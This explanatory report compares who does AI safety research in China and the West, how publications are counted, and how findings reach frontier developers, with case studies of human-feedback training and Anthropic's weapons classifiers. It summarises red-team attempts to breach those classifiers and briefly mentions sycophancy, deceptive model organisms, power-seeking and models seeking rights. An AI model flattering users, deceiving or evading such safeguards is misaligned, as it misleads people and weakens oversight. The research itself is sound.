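# Who does AI safety research in China and in the West, and how it reaches the companies that build frontier models

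## The two arrangements and the path from research to practice

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers in China and in the West both work on the risks of the most capable systems, but for different employers. In the United States and Britain, the companies that build those systems do much of the research themselves, and a cluster of donor-funded nonprofits works alongside them. In China the work sits mostly in universities and in laboratories with government backing. (From here on, "the West" is short for the United States and Britain.)

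A paper about a dangerous flaw in a model protects nobody until the model's developer acts on it. The question behind the comparison is therefore which arrangement better turns research into safety practice, and how far the evidence can answer that. Safety practice means what a developer does to its models and releases. It covers training, testing, safeguards, monitoring, disclosure and sometimes a decision not to release a model.

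The contrast is one of proportion, since Western universities also produce a great deal of safety research and not all Chinese work is academic. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, identified 11 leading Chinese groups. Most were in universities, but the list also included a team at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. Concordia AI left ByteDance off its map of the groups' locations because staff in the United States had done the relevant work.

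### The institutions

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leading Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Everyone else in the field depends on these developers to some degree, because only the developer holds its unreleased models and can change how it trains the next one.

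University professors and doctoral students choose topics they can publish on and get funding for, and they seldom have the computing power to train a frontier model. Tsinghua University in Beijing is the Chinese university this report mentions most.

Safety nonprofits employ full-time researchers outside both companies and universities. Redwood Research, in the US, investigated a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the donor organisation Coefficient Giving. China has few such bodies. Concordia AI is the closest equivalent, and Ng, a member of its staff, calls it a social enterprise in *AI Policy in China*.

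Government institutes test models and advise ministers. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), dates from February 2025 and is instead a network of eight existing institutions. These include Tsinghua, Peking University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry; DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* lists all eight. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the network mainly represents China abroad and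 advises the government. It does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

Two of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, are state-backed laboratories, meaning research institutes that central or local government founded or mainly funds. Both build models as well as study them, so they are partly researchers and partly developers.

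### How each arrangement arose

Western safety research began with a handful of people and a handful of donors. *Nathan Goes to China*, a summer 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (which Anthropic sponsors), traces essentially the whole Western field to nonprofits in which a few eccentrics won over one wealthy patron and then pursued an unpopular idea for a decade. That account is broadly right but slightly overstates the case, because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI were early and influential, and both belonged to universities, although donors paid for much of their work. The move into companies grew out of these origins. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, some of its staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and both companies hired from the small pool of people already thinking about the subject.

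Donors still matter, but their money is less separate from the industry than it was. Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding will not come until AI companies list on the stock market. If so, Western nonprofits face a financial as well as a practical limit on how independent they can be from the firms they scrutinise.

Singer and colleagues trace concern about AI safety in China to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It reached policy in 2021, when the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. Technical work increased noticeably in 2023. That May, Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence international statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in November China joined the declaration at Bletchley Park. The creation of the British and American institutes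 gave well-connected Chinese experts a model to copy. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, and CnAISDA launched seven months later.

Chinese safety research is concentrated in universities partly because academics are a normal channel for policy ideas, and the leading ones advise senior officials directly. University presidents are generally Party officials, Singer and colleagues note, so research priorities tend to match national ones. There were also few alternatives to universities. Foreign nonprofits must either register a representative office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through that partner's bank account. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) explains these rules and cites Nick Corvino, an essayist for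 the newsletter ChinaTalk, who says independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Nobody seems to have good figures on this, as EconoTimes notes, but Corvino's account is consistent with Concordia AI's count, which by July 2026 placed 20 of China's 28 leading groups in universities.

State funding did not fill the gap either, at least at first. In an early report, the Shanghai news outlet Sixth Tone cited Concordia AI's view that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, though one new grant programme was a possible sign of change.

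The two origins produced different kinds of researchers. The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked a Chinese professor with a long list of safety papers whether colleagues discussed their estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe over lunch. The professor said they didn't, and wondered whether Americans really did. Someone on an academic career track has a reason to choose questions that journals and grant committees recognise, while an unconventional researcher funded by donors has more freedom to choose odd questions and to spend ten years being wrong about them.

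### Frontier safety and content safety

In this report, frontier safety research means technical work on three problems of advanced general-purpose models: severe misuse, reliability under attack, and loss of human control. It includes tests of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, as well as OpenEval, Tianjin University's set of tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models.

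Content safety, the effort to keep a model's output within legal and political limits, is the oldest concern of Chinese AI regulation. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to assess their systems, and Singer and colleagues describe those assessments as aimed mainly at politically sensitive content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that companies deal with most, added a series of standards in March 2025. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites these standards as evidence that the official Chinese idea of safety differs fundamentally from the Western one.

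That reading is fair for the regulations but too simple for the research, where one test often covers both concerns. CAICT's evaluation platform, Fangsheng, scores models for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank IAPS, it also appears to check whether a model makes "appeals for rights" on its own behalf, which is a concern about loss of control. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. The training that makes a model decline a question about nerve agents can also make it decline one about the Tiananmen protests.

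Changes to one Chinese technical standard show which risks its drafters treated as lower priorities. IAPS reports that an early draft mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. When officials began turning the standard into a more authoritative national one, the first draft left those risks out. A Chinese developer can therefore work hard on what it calls safety, and satisfy its regulator, while doing little work on frontier safety. Evidence about each company is needed to tell whether developers actually do this.

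### The word *anquan*

Language adds to the confusion, because Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), explains the difference with a formula from the British computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety is about the system harming its surroundings and security is about the surroundings harming the system.

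Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, thinks using the single word *anquan* for both safety and security causes real mistakes. Zhao's example is a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have a countermeasure for every hazard they have identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs code that alters what the car perceives. This security failure invalidates the safety argument. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, a reviewer may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not who might attack the car. Zhao proposes that engineers keep *anquan* for safety and write *anbao* (安保) for security, while leaving the names of existing laws and standards unchanged.

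*Anquan* also has a political meaning. It appears in the official phrase for national security, which Decoding China's *Security* defines as, above all, protecting the Party's hold on power. A Chinese document on "AI *anquan*" may concern rogue models, stolen data, forbidden opinions or some mixture, and English readers see whichever word the translator chose. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) uses "AI Security" for a think tank's white paper on the subject, while *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, uses "safety/security" in its text.

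Comparisons of the two countries can err in both directions because of how work is labeled. A search for papers on *anquan* also returns work on data protection and censorship, which makes Chinese frontier safety research look bigger than it is. Committee names can mislead in the same way. Concordia AI found in 2024 that several industry associations had set up groups on AI *anquan* that focused mainly on content and data. But a name can also hide relevant work. The body behind a voluntary Chinese framework that discusses loss of human control is formally a committee on *cybersecurity* standards, so a Western reader skimming for "AI safety" would miss it.

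English usage is also inconsistent. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reports experts' worry that a narrow definition would drop concerns such as bias. The International AI Safety Report treats malicious use as a safety matter, which *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) identifies as one of several inconsistencies. The definition of frontier safety research given above deliberately covers parts of both safety and security, since misuse and attacks both involve an adversary. Concordia AI uses a similar boundary, including misuse and resistance to attack but excluding the protection of data centres and of the files that contain a model. The only dependable way to classify research is by what the researchers did, rather than by its label.

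### Five steps from a question to a safer model

A piece of safety research has to get through five steps before it makes any difference to the public.

1. Question: someone chooses a problem to study.
2. Access: that person gets a model to study and the computing power to do it.
3. Result: the study finds something.
4. Uptake: a developer starts to use the finding in its safety practice.
5. Check: someone verifies that the change works.

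Suppose researchers find that a chat model refuses dangerous requests less reliably as a conversation gets longer. It complies with 2 percent of such requests in the first few exchanges and 20 percent after a hundred.

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer spots this first, in records of how customers use the product. The engineer's manager agrees that it matters, which is enough for work to start. Access is easy because the company's next model is already running on its own machines. Within a week, the team has run thousands of long test conversations and measured the 20 percent failure rate. It also finds that the rate drops to 3 percent when long conversations are added to post-training, which follows the first large training run and shapes how a model behaves. For uptake, the engineer has to persuade colleagues down the corridor to include the new data before the launch date. They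 may refuse because the remedy could make the model more irritating to use or delay the release. If they agree, the same company reruns the same tests and declares the problem fixed. Outsiders learn of it only if the company chooses to tell them.

If a doctoral student finds the effect instead, while using a public chatbot, the student needs a supervisor who likes the topic and a grant that covers it. The company will not share its unreleased model, so the student downloads a few open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and alter, and pays for a limited number of queries to closed models. The effect appears in all of them. The student can test the remedy only on a small open model, where it works. The paper comes out several months later, when the developers are already selling newer models.

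At this point no one has to act on the paper. For anything to happen, someone at a developer must notice it among thousands of others, believe that a result from a small model holds for a huge one, repeat the experiment, and win the same argument about the launch date that the engineer had to win. The student has one advantage in the final step, because the method is public and any competent outsider can run the test on the next model and report whether the refusals hold.

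Research done inside a company has a short path to practice, but one employer controls the whole path and can withhold the result. University researchers choose their questions more freely, and their work ends with a public test, but there is a gap between doing the research and getting a company to use it. Professors in Beijing and Boston face much the same gap. The countries differ in how much of their research has to cross it and in who might help.

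Government is the obvious candidate for carrying research into practice, but neither side has a finished system. CAICT invites Chinese companies to register for its 2026 round of tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single body in the United States is responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and that the testing process begun by a June 2026 executive order is voluntary. It sees a parallel problem, structured differently, among China's many ministries and agencies.

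Uptake is also the hardest of the five steps to observe. If the developer's next model does hold firm in long conversations, the student's paper may have prompted the change. But the company's own staff may have found the flaw a year earlier without disclosing it, or a change in the training data may have fixed it by accident. A citation in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, would be good evidence of a link. So would a study that the developer's staff and the student wrote together. Outsiders often have only a similarity between a paper and a later safeguard, which is weak evidence.

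## Counting who produces the research

It is easier to observe who produces safety research than whether companies use it, because nearly every paper names its authors' employers. Deciding which papers to count is harder. A broad definition of safety research includes tens of thousands of articles, many only loosely connected to frontier models, while a narrow one leaves a few dozen a month, so few that small choices about what to include affect the result. The definition also makes a good deal of difference to how well the counts support the usual account, in which companies and nonprofits do the work in the West that universities do in China.

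### The broad count

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. American organisations contributed to 11,829 of them, about a fifth of the world total, Chinese organisations to 6,772, and British organisations to 2,471. ETO credits an article to a country if at least one author works for an organisation there, so a paper co-written by researchers in London and Boston counts towards both countries' totals. The United States and Britain together therefore have at most 14,300 articles, a little over twice China's number.

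The American lead is probably shrinking. Chinese output grew by 365 percent over the period and American output by 66 percent, so a six-year total makes China look further behind than it now is. Chinese and American articles are about equally likely to be highly cited. The most-cited tenth of each year's articles, as ranked by ETO, includes 1,643 American and 916 Chinese articles, about 14 percent of each country's output. The American articles in this group average more citations, 235 against 172.

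Carnegie Mellon University has produced the most articles of any organisation, with 646. Tsinghua follows with 588, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body that runs research institutes across the country, has 494. MIT, Stanford and Berkeley come next. The highest-ranked company is seventh, with 363 articles. It is almost certainly Google, which ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a summary of the previous edition, named among the three biggest producers of any kind. Tsinghua ranks first for most-cited articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126.

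ETO identified these articles with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and nobody read them all to check that they belonged. To build the classifier, ETO's staff wrote rules of thumb, such as whether certain keywords appear, and tested each rule on a sample of articles. They kept the rules for which at least 74 percent of the sample articles picked were about safety. ETO used those rules to roughly label a larger set of articles and trained the classifier on the labels. It then ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in a collection that, according to ETO's *Documentation*, holds more than 280 million scholarly works.

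The 74 percent is a minimum for the rules, and the finished classifier may do better or worse. ETO acknowledges that the classifier produces false positives and calls all the figures estimates. If a quarter of the articles do not belong and the errors are spread evenly, the United States drops to about 8,900 and China to about 5,100, but the ratio between them stays the same. Uneven errors would be more serious because they would distort the comparison. For example, if engineers in one country write more papers about the "robust" control of factory machinery, and the classifier mislabels some of these as AI safety, that country's total is inflated more than the other's.

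ETO also used a very broad definition of safety research, which includes security and related concerns. Robert Bosch, the German car parts maker, ranks eighth among companies with 93 articles, presumably because of work on topics such as automated driving. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so each has at most 76 articles in ETO's count, the number for tenth-placed Baidu. Even with this broad definition, ETO found in the previous edition that safety made up only about 2 percent of all AI research.

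Another reason not to rely on small differences is that ETO's data or sorting method must have changed between editions. The previous edition, covering 2018 to 2023, attributed 30 percent of about 45,000 articles to American organisations, or roughly 13,500. The newer one, covering 2019 to 2024, attributes 11,829 to them, although replacing an early year with a later one should have raised the total in a growing field. Tsinghua rose from fifth place to second between the two editions, and some of that rise may be due to the change in data or method.

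### Companies against universities in the broad count

ETO's figures allow a rough test of the idea that companies matter more in the West. The test divides the total for the two most productive companies in the United States by the total for its two most productive research institutions, then does the same for China.

| Country | Top two companies | Top two research institutions | Ratio by articles | Ratio by citations |
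|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Google and Microsoft: 689 | Carnegie Mellon and MIT: 1,098 | 0.63 | 1.15 |
| China | Tencent and Alibaba: 287 | Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences: 1,082 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The leading American companies published 63 articles for every 100 from the leading American universities, while the leading Chinese companies published 27 for every 100 from the leading Chinese academic institutions. The last column shows each organisation's article count multiplied by its average citations per article. By this measure the two American companies overtake the two universities, mostly because of Google, whose articles average about 200 citations, more than those of any other organisation near the top of the rankings. However, a few famous papers can raise an average substantially, and Chinese papers are generally newer and have had less time to collect citations.

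Joint papers distort both ratios, because an article by Alibaba and Tsinghua counts once for the companies and once for the institutions. Suppose 100 of the 287 Chinese company articles had a co-author at Tsinghua or the Academy. Removing those 100 would leave the companies with 187 articles and the institutions with 982, lowering the ratio from 0.27 to 0.19. Removing 100 joint papers from the American figures would lower that ratio only from 0.63 to 0.59. The real contrast may well be larger than the one in the table, particularly if Chinese companies do more of their safety research with professors than American companies do. Checking this would require the underlying list of articles, which ETO cannot release in raw form because of its licences.

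The choice of two companies and two institutions is also arbitrary. The three most productive American companies account for at most 8 percent of American articles, and the three most productive Chinese companies for at most 5 percent of Chinese ones. The American share is still larger, as expected, but the gap is much narrower on this measure. No single number reliably shows how much more companies matter in the United States.

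Companies produce a small part of Western safety research by number of articles, and universities produce the most in both countries. Neither calculation supports the claim that companies produce most Western safety research.

But ETO's count is badly suited to the companies that matter most here. OpenAI and Anthropic put much of their research on their own websites, and Anthropic publishes some findings only on a separate alignment blog, which a count of scholarly articles misses. Google and Microsoft have long published more like universities. A ratio based on those two firms therefore reflects which companies tend to publish scholarly articles as well as which do the research.

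ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, which lowers China's total by an unknown amount. The omission may also overstate companies' share of Chinese research, if their researchers aim for international conferences while some academics write for domestic journals.

Counts can also differ in how they assign nationality. ETO lists Microsoft as an American company, while Concordia AI includes Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia among the key Chinese groups. A paper from that laboratory in Beijing could therefore count as American corporate research in one and Chinese research in the other.

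### Frontier papers in China

Concordia AI instead used a definition narrow enough that people could check the papers. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, it collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It kept only those about large models or about AI models for scientific research. This rule made the collection more reliable but excluded many relevant papers that used smaller models.

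The result was an average of about 6 papers a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six. According to EconoTimes, Concordia AI counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Chinese output therefore grew from one or two such papers a week in 2023 to about two a day. The early figures are averages and the later ones are single months, which can be unusually high or low, but no plausible correction would erase the rise from 15 to 57. Part of the rise reflects the growth of AI research generally.

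Concordia AI's figures on the split between universities and other organizations count research groups. In 2024, a group qualified if at least one of its members was among the last two or three names on three or more papers. The senior researchers who guided the work are usually listed there. Between October 2023 and May 2024, the list shrank from 13 groups to 11 even though the number of papers was rising quickly, because Concordia AI had tightened its criteria and merged two Tsinghua teams. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of the size of the field.

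University groups make up 20 of the 28 groups (71 percent) on the July 2026 list, but they did not necessarily produce 71 percent of the papers, since one big laboratory can easily publish more than several professors. Shanghai AI Laboratory alone co-authored roughly one paper in ten, though many of those papers may also have had university authors. The method also favours universities somewhat, since a professor who supervises many students will appear last on many papers, while a company team whose senior authors change may never reach three. Even allowing generously for these effects, the universities' lead looks too large to be a product of the method alone.

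### Eighty papers from three Western companies

The nearest Western equivalent covers only companies. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wanted to know which research the companies were likely to neglect, so that governments and donors could pay for it instead.

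Delaney and colleagues counted a paper if it helped make AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, and if it either appeared on one of the three companies' websites or had a first author who worked at one of them. They went through the websites by hand and searched a preprint server for titles with certain keywords. They found 80 papers and put each into the category that suited it best.

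| Research area | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training models on people's judgments, even where the output is hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can follow | 19 |
| Robustness | Keeping behavior reliable when inputs are strange or hostile | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
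| Power-seeking tendencies | Detecting and reducing a model's tendency to seek power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Deliberately removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Creating models that deceive or misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
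| Multi-agent safety | Managing risks from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limiting the damage a model could do if it were misaligned | 0 |

The research in the top row has the clearest commercial payoff. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, began as a safety technique. It also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult customers.

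Companies keep some research to themselves, so published papers alone might mislead. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered companies' incentives, asking whether work in each category would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They left out the values of staff and founders, arguing that nobody can tell which research topics those values would favour and that profit may come to matter more as the stakes rise.

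On this basis they expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. A company has an obvious reason to be nervous about model organisms, since a vivid demonstration of a deceptive model is a good argument for regulating the company. The forecast has proved partly wrong, because Anthropic has since released model organisms of its own. Controlling untrusted AIs also had no papers but was not listed as a neglected area, and a reader of the study reasonably asked why.

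The sharpest criticism came from Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, one of the companies covered. Replying to *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, he said the study had missed about half of the laboratory's work on mechanistic interpretability. He listed three missing papers, plus two more that would count if the study defined interpretability as loosely as it had defined human feedback. Delaney answered that the papers had no matching keyword in their titles and no link from the company's website. They stayed out because adding papers by hand for only one company would have been unfair to the others.

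The omission is a problem for ranking the three companies but hardly affects the overall pattern. Including all five papers would raise interpretability from 24 to 28 percent of the total, and it would remain in second place.

Conmy's other complaint is harder to fix. The study counted a set of Anthropic's research updates because Anthropic's website listed it as a paper, but left out Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy thought were just as good. Delaney's policy was to accept each company's own definition of a paper. This is a defensible way to avoid arguments, but it gives a higher count to companies that label their posts as papers more freely. Stein-Perlman objected that counting papers doesn't measure how good they are.

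The share of a company's publications that deals with safety is hard to interpret because it depends on what else the company publishes. Frontier developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety probably makes up a far larger share of their publications than of their work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, so its safety share would look small beside Anthropic's even if the two companies had equally large safety teams.

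### Why the narrow counts do not fit together

Eighty papers in 31 months is about 2.6 a month. Concordia AI found nearly 15 a month in China at the end of roughly the same period. These rates are not evidence that China produces almost six times as much frontier safety research as the West.

The biggest problem is that the Chinese figure covers a whole country and the Western one covers three companies. Papers from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Oxford, Redwood Research and the British government's institute count toward the 80 only if one of those companies employed the first author or posted the paper. Microsoft, Meta and, until April 2023, the parts of Google outside DeepMind are also missing. The Western average also goes back to January 2022, when the field was smaller, while the figure of 15 comes from the busiest six months in Concordia AI's collection.

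The subjects overlap only in part. Concordia AI included methods for watermarking model output and detecting deepfakes, which Delaney and colleagues would mostly have treated as a separate field. Concordia AI also excluded smaller models, which Delaney and colleagues had no rule against. This matters most for interpretability, where researchers often study small networks because large ones are too complicated. Interpretability ranked second among the Western companies' topics but was scarce in Concordia AI's collection. Some of that difference may be real, but Concordia AI attributes part of the scarcity to its exclusion of smaller models.

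A fair comparison would need to apply the same counting rule to companies, universities and nonprofits in both China and the West. The West seems to have no counterpart to Concordia AI's database that would make this possible. Stein-Perlman later compiled a list of safety papers for 2023 and 2024, but it too covers only companies.

This leaves Western nonprofits almost entirely uncounted. None appears among ETO's ten most productive organisations, which is unsurprising because they are small and often publish on their own sites and on forums. The best available substitute for a count is the opinion of people who know the field. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, itself one of the outside organisations, said that research from outside the companies was competitive in total with research from inside them, and that outsiders had probably contributed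 more to safety progress overall. He also thought that counting papers was a bad way to compare the two. Another reader guessed that outsiders had written more than 90 papers on unlearning alone in the period when the three companies published two. If that guess is roughly right, the companies' share of published work is small in the narrow field as well as in the broad one.

### What remains of the contrast

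The Chinese half of the usual account holds up well in both the narrow and broad counts, which use quite different methods. Universities supply most of the leading groups in the narrow count, and in the broad count Tencent and Alibaba publish about a quarter as much as Tsinghua and the Academy of Sciences.

The Western half needs rewording. American companies publish more, relative to universities, than Chinese companies do, and other researchers cite Google's papers far more often than those of any university near the top of ETO's list. But universities still write more papers than companies do, so a Western finding, like a Chinese one, usually comes from outside the company that would have to act on it. Nonprofits may be prominent in Western safety research, but the only evidence is their reputation and the judgment of insiders, because no one appears to have measured it.

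Unpublished work could considerably change the Western picture. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons a company might keep a safety result private: publishing it might help competitors build better models, it might help attackers get past a safeguard, or staff might not want to write a paper. These reasons apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba as much as to OpenAI. For example, if an engineer found that a model's refusals weaken in long conversations and fixed the problem before launch without publishing the result, none of these counts would include that work.

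## Research inside Western companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have resources that no outsider has, which let them make safety fixes that outsiders can't. Such a fix may protect more people than most papers do, even if the company never publishes it.

### What insiders have

The most obvious advantage company researchers have is access to unreleased models. They can also test the intermediate versions that engineers save during training, which show roughly when an unwanted behavior appeared. An outsider who finds the same behavior in the released model has to guess whether the original training text, the human ratings or a late adjustment caused it.

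Companies also know how people use their models. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, list what outsiders lack: logs of real conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms that shape a model's behavior, and the company's internal test scores. They conclude that outsiders can hardly verify a developer's claims about safety. That is a little too strong for claims that anyone can test by prompting a released model, but about right for claims about how often something goes wrong among millions of users.

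Researchers inside these companies also have the computing power to test a fix on a full-sized model, and they can ask the colleagues who run post-training to adopt it.

A company can respond to a research finding by changing the training data or objective, so that the model behaves differently everywhere. It can instead leave the model as it is and add a safeguard to the running service, such as a filter that blocks certain answers. It can also add a test to the system card, which is usually the easiest option but may change nothing else. For example, Strauss and colleagues complain that companies acknowledge in system cards that models might manipulate people's opinions, but don't describe a matching safeguard. Finally, the company can hold the model back from release.

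### Learning from human feedback

The best-known safety method used in training took about four and a half years to get from a paper to a standard product. In June 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train a system toward a goal that nobody could write as a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of the system's behavior and picked the better clip in each pair. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. The system then practiced against the reward model's scores, so a person didn't have to judge every attempt. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

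OpenAI spent the next few years applying the method to text, beginning with narrow tasks such as summarizing. For InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model, it hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version used under 2 percent as much computing as training GPT-3. The extra training also made the model worse at some standard language tests, but OpenAI reduced this loss by mixing in some of the original training text. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for software developers who paid to use its models. In November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

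DeepMind had helped invent the method of training models on human feedback but was slower to use it in a product. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained this way, but kept it as a research project. Google's Gemini models, which also use human feedback, came out at the end of 2023. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who both co-wrote the 2017 paper, had by then left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, which used the method too. The method therefore spread through people changing jobs as well as through publication.

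Human feedback was easy for companies to adopt because it also improved the product, so nobody had to argue for safety at the expense of sales. But people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, and a model trained on those ratings can learn to flatter. Strauss and colleagues cite this flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, as a dangerous side effect that alignment research has overlooked.

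### Classifiers against weapons misuse

Anthropic's classifiers are programs that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and block the answer if they find it. They are a harder test of whether companies adopt safety research, because they do almost nothing for ordinary customers, use computing power and occasionally block answers to harmless questions.

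The demand for the classifiers came from company policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework (a plan that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards). Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop the classifiers, because it could not otherwise have met its own standard for more capable models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the method in January, and the company switched on the safeguards in May. Four months from paper to product is very fast, but the company had wanted the result for well over a year before the paper appeared.

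The first version added 23 percent to the computing needed to run the model, and it refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, or about one request in 260. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer, so an attacker could get through if neither the request nor the answer looked suspicious alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with both problems. The team first replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This was more secure but took 50% more computation. They then split the work into two stages, so that a lightweight classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a better one. Finally, they replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the main model computes as it writes.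 The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. By the team's estimate for one of Google's open models, a probe needs about 20,000 times less arithmetic per word fragment than a small separate classifier.

To measure security, Anthropic paid people to attack each system and try to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the useful detail that an unprotected model would give.

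| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most convincing result. The first version added about 23 percent to the cost of running the model. If the earlier pair added about the same, the final system adds less than 1 percent.

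The gain in security is less certain, because the last row rests on a single breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier pair's rate, that many attempts would produce three or four breaches on average, but one or none about one time in nine by chance. The tests also differed somewhat in their questions and rewards. Nobody in the paid program found a method that worked on all eight questions against either two-stage system, but expert attackers outside the program broke the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

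The paper's main comparison of refusal rates, 0.05 percent against 0.38 percent, makes the improvement look larger than the table does. By the time of these tests, the earlier kind of system was refusing only 0.073 percent of requests, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe was also more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions. Even so, one refusal in 2,000 requests is a minor inconvenience for most customers, though a more annoying one for biologists.

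Very little of this work could have happened at a university. The probe reads the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose parameters Anthropic does not share, and the second-stage classifier is a retrained version of another Anthropic model. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals by running the system on a month of real customer traffic, starting December 1, 2025. They used a "shadow deployment", which records what a safeguard would have done without letting it act. An academic could invent the probe and test it on an open-weight model, but could not measure the figure a product manager most wants to know, how often it would refuse real requests, which was one in 2,000.

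By the autumn of 2026, the misuse classifiers that had helped Anthropic release models in 2025 had become a reason to delay new ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers were not yet good enough for them. Anthropic itself set the standard and decided that it had fallen short, although it has since given some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

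Anthropic says that some other companies have added classifiers against biological weapons "in a similar vein" to its own, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that such practices spread because competitors can copy published methods and because they lose recruits to a company with a better reputation. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies soon become more interested in that practice.

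This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the company that benefits from the story. Ideas also travel in the other direction. OpenAI had described a two-stage filter in 2025, with a quick check for biological topics followed by a more careful one, and Cunningham and colleagues cite it as related work. It is unclear from their paper whether Anthropic borrowed the idea or reached it independently.

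### Neglected topics and unpublished results

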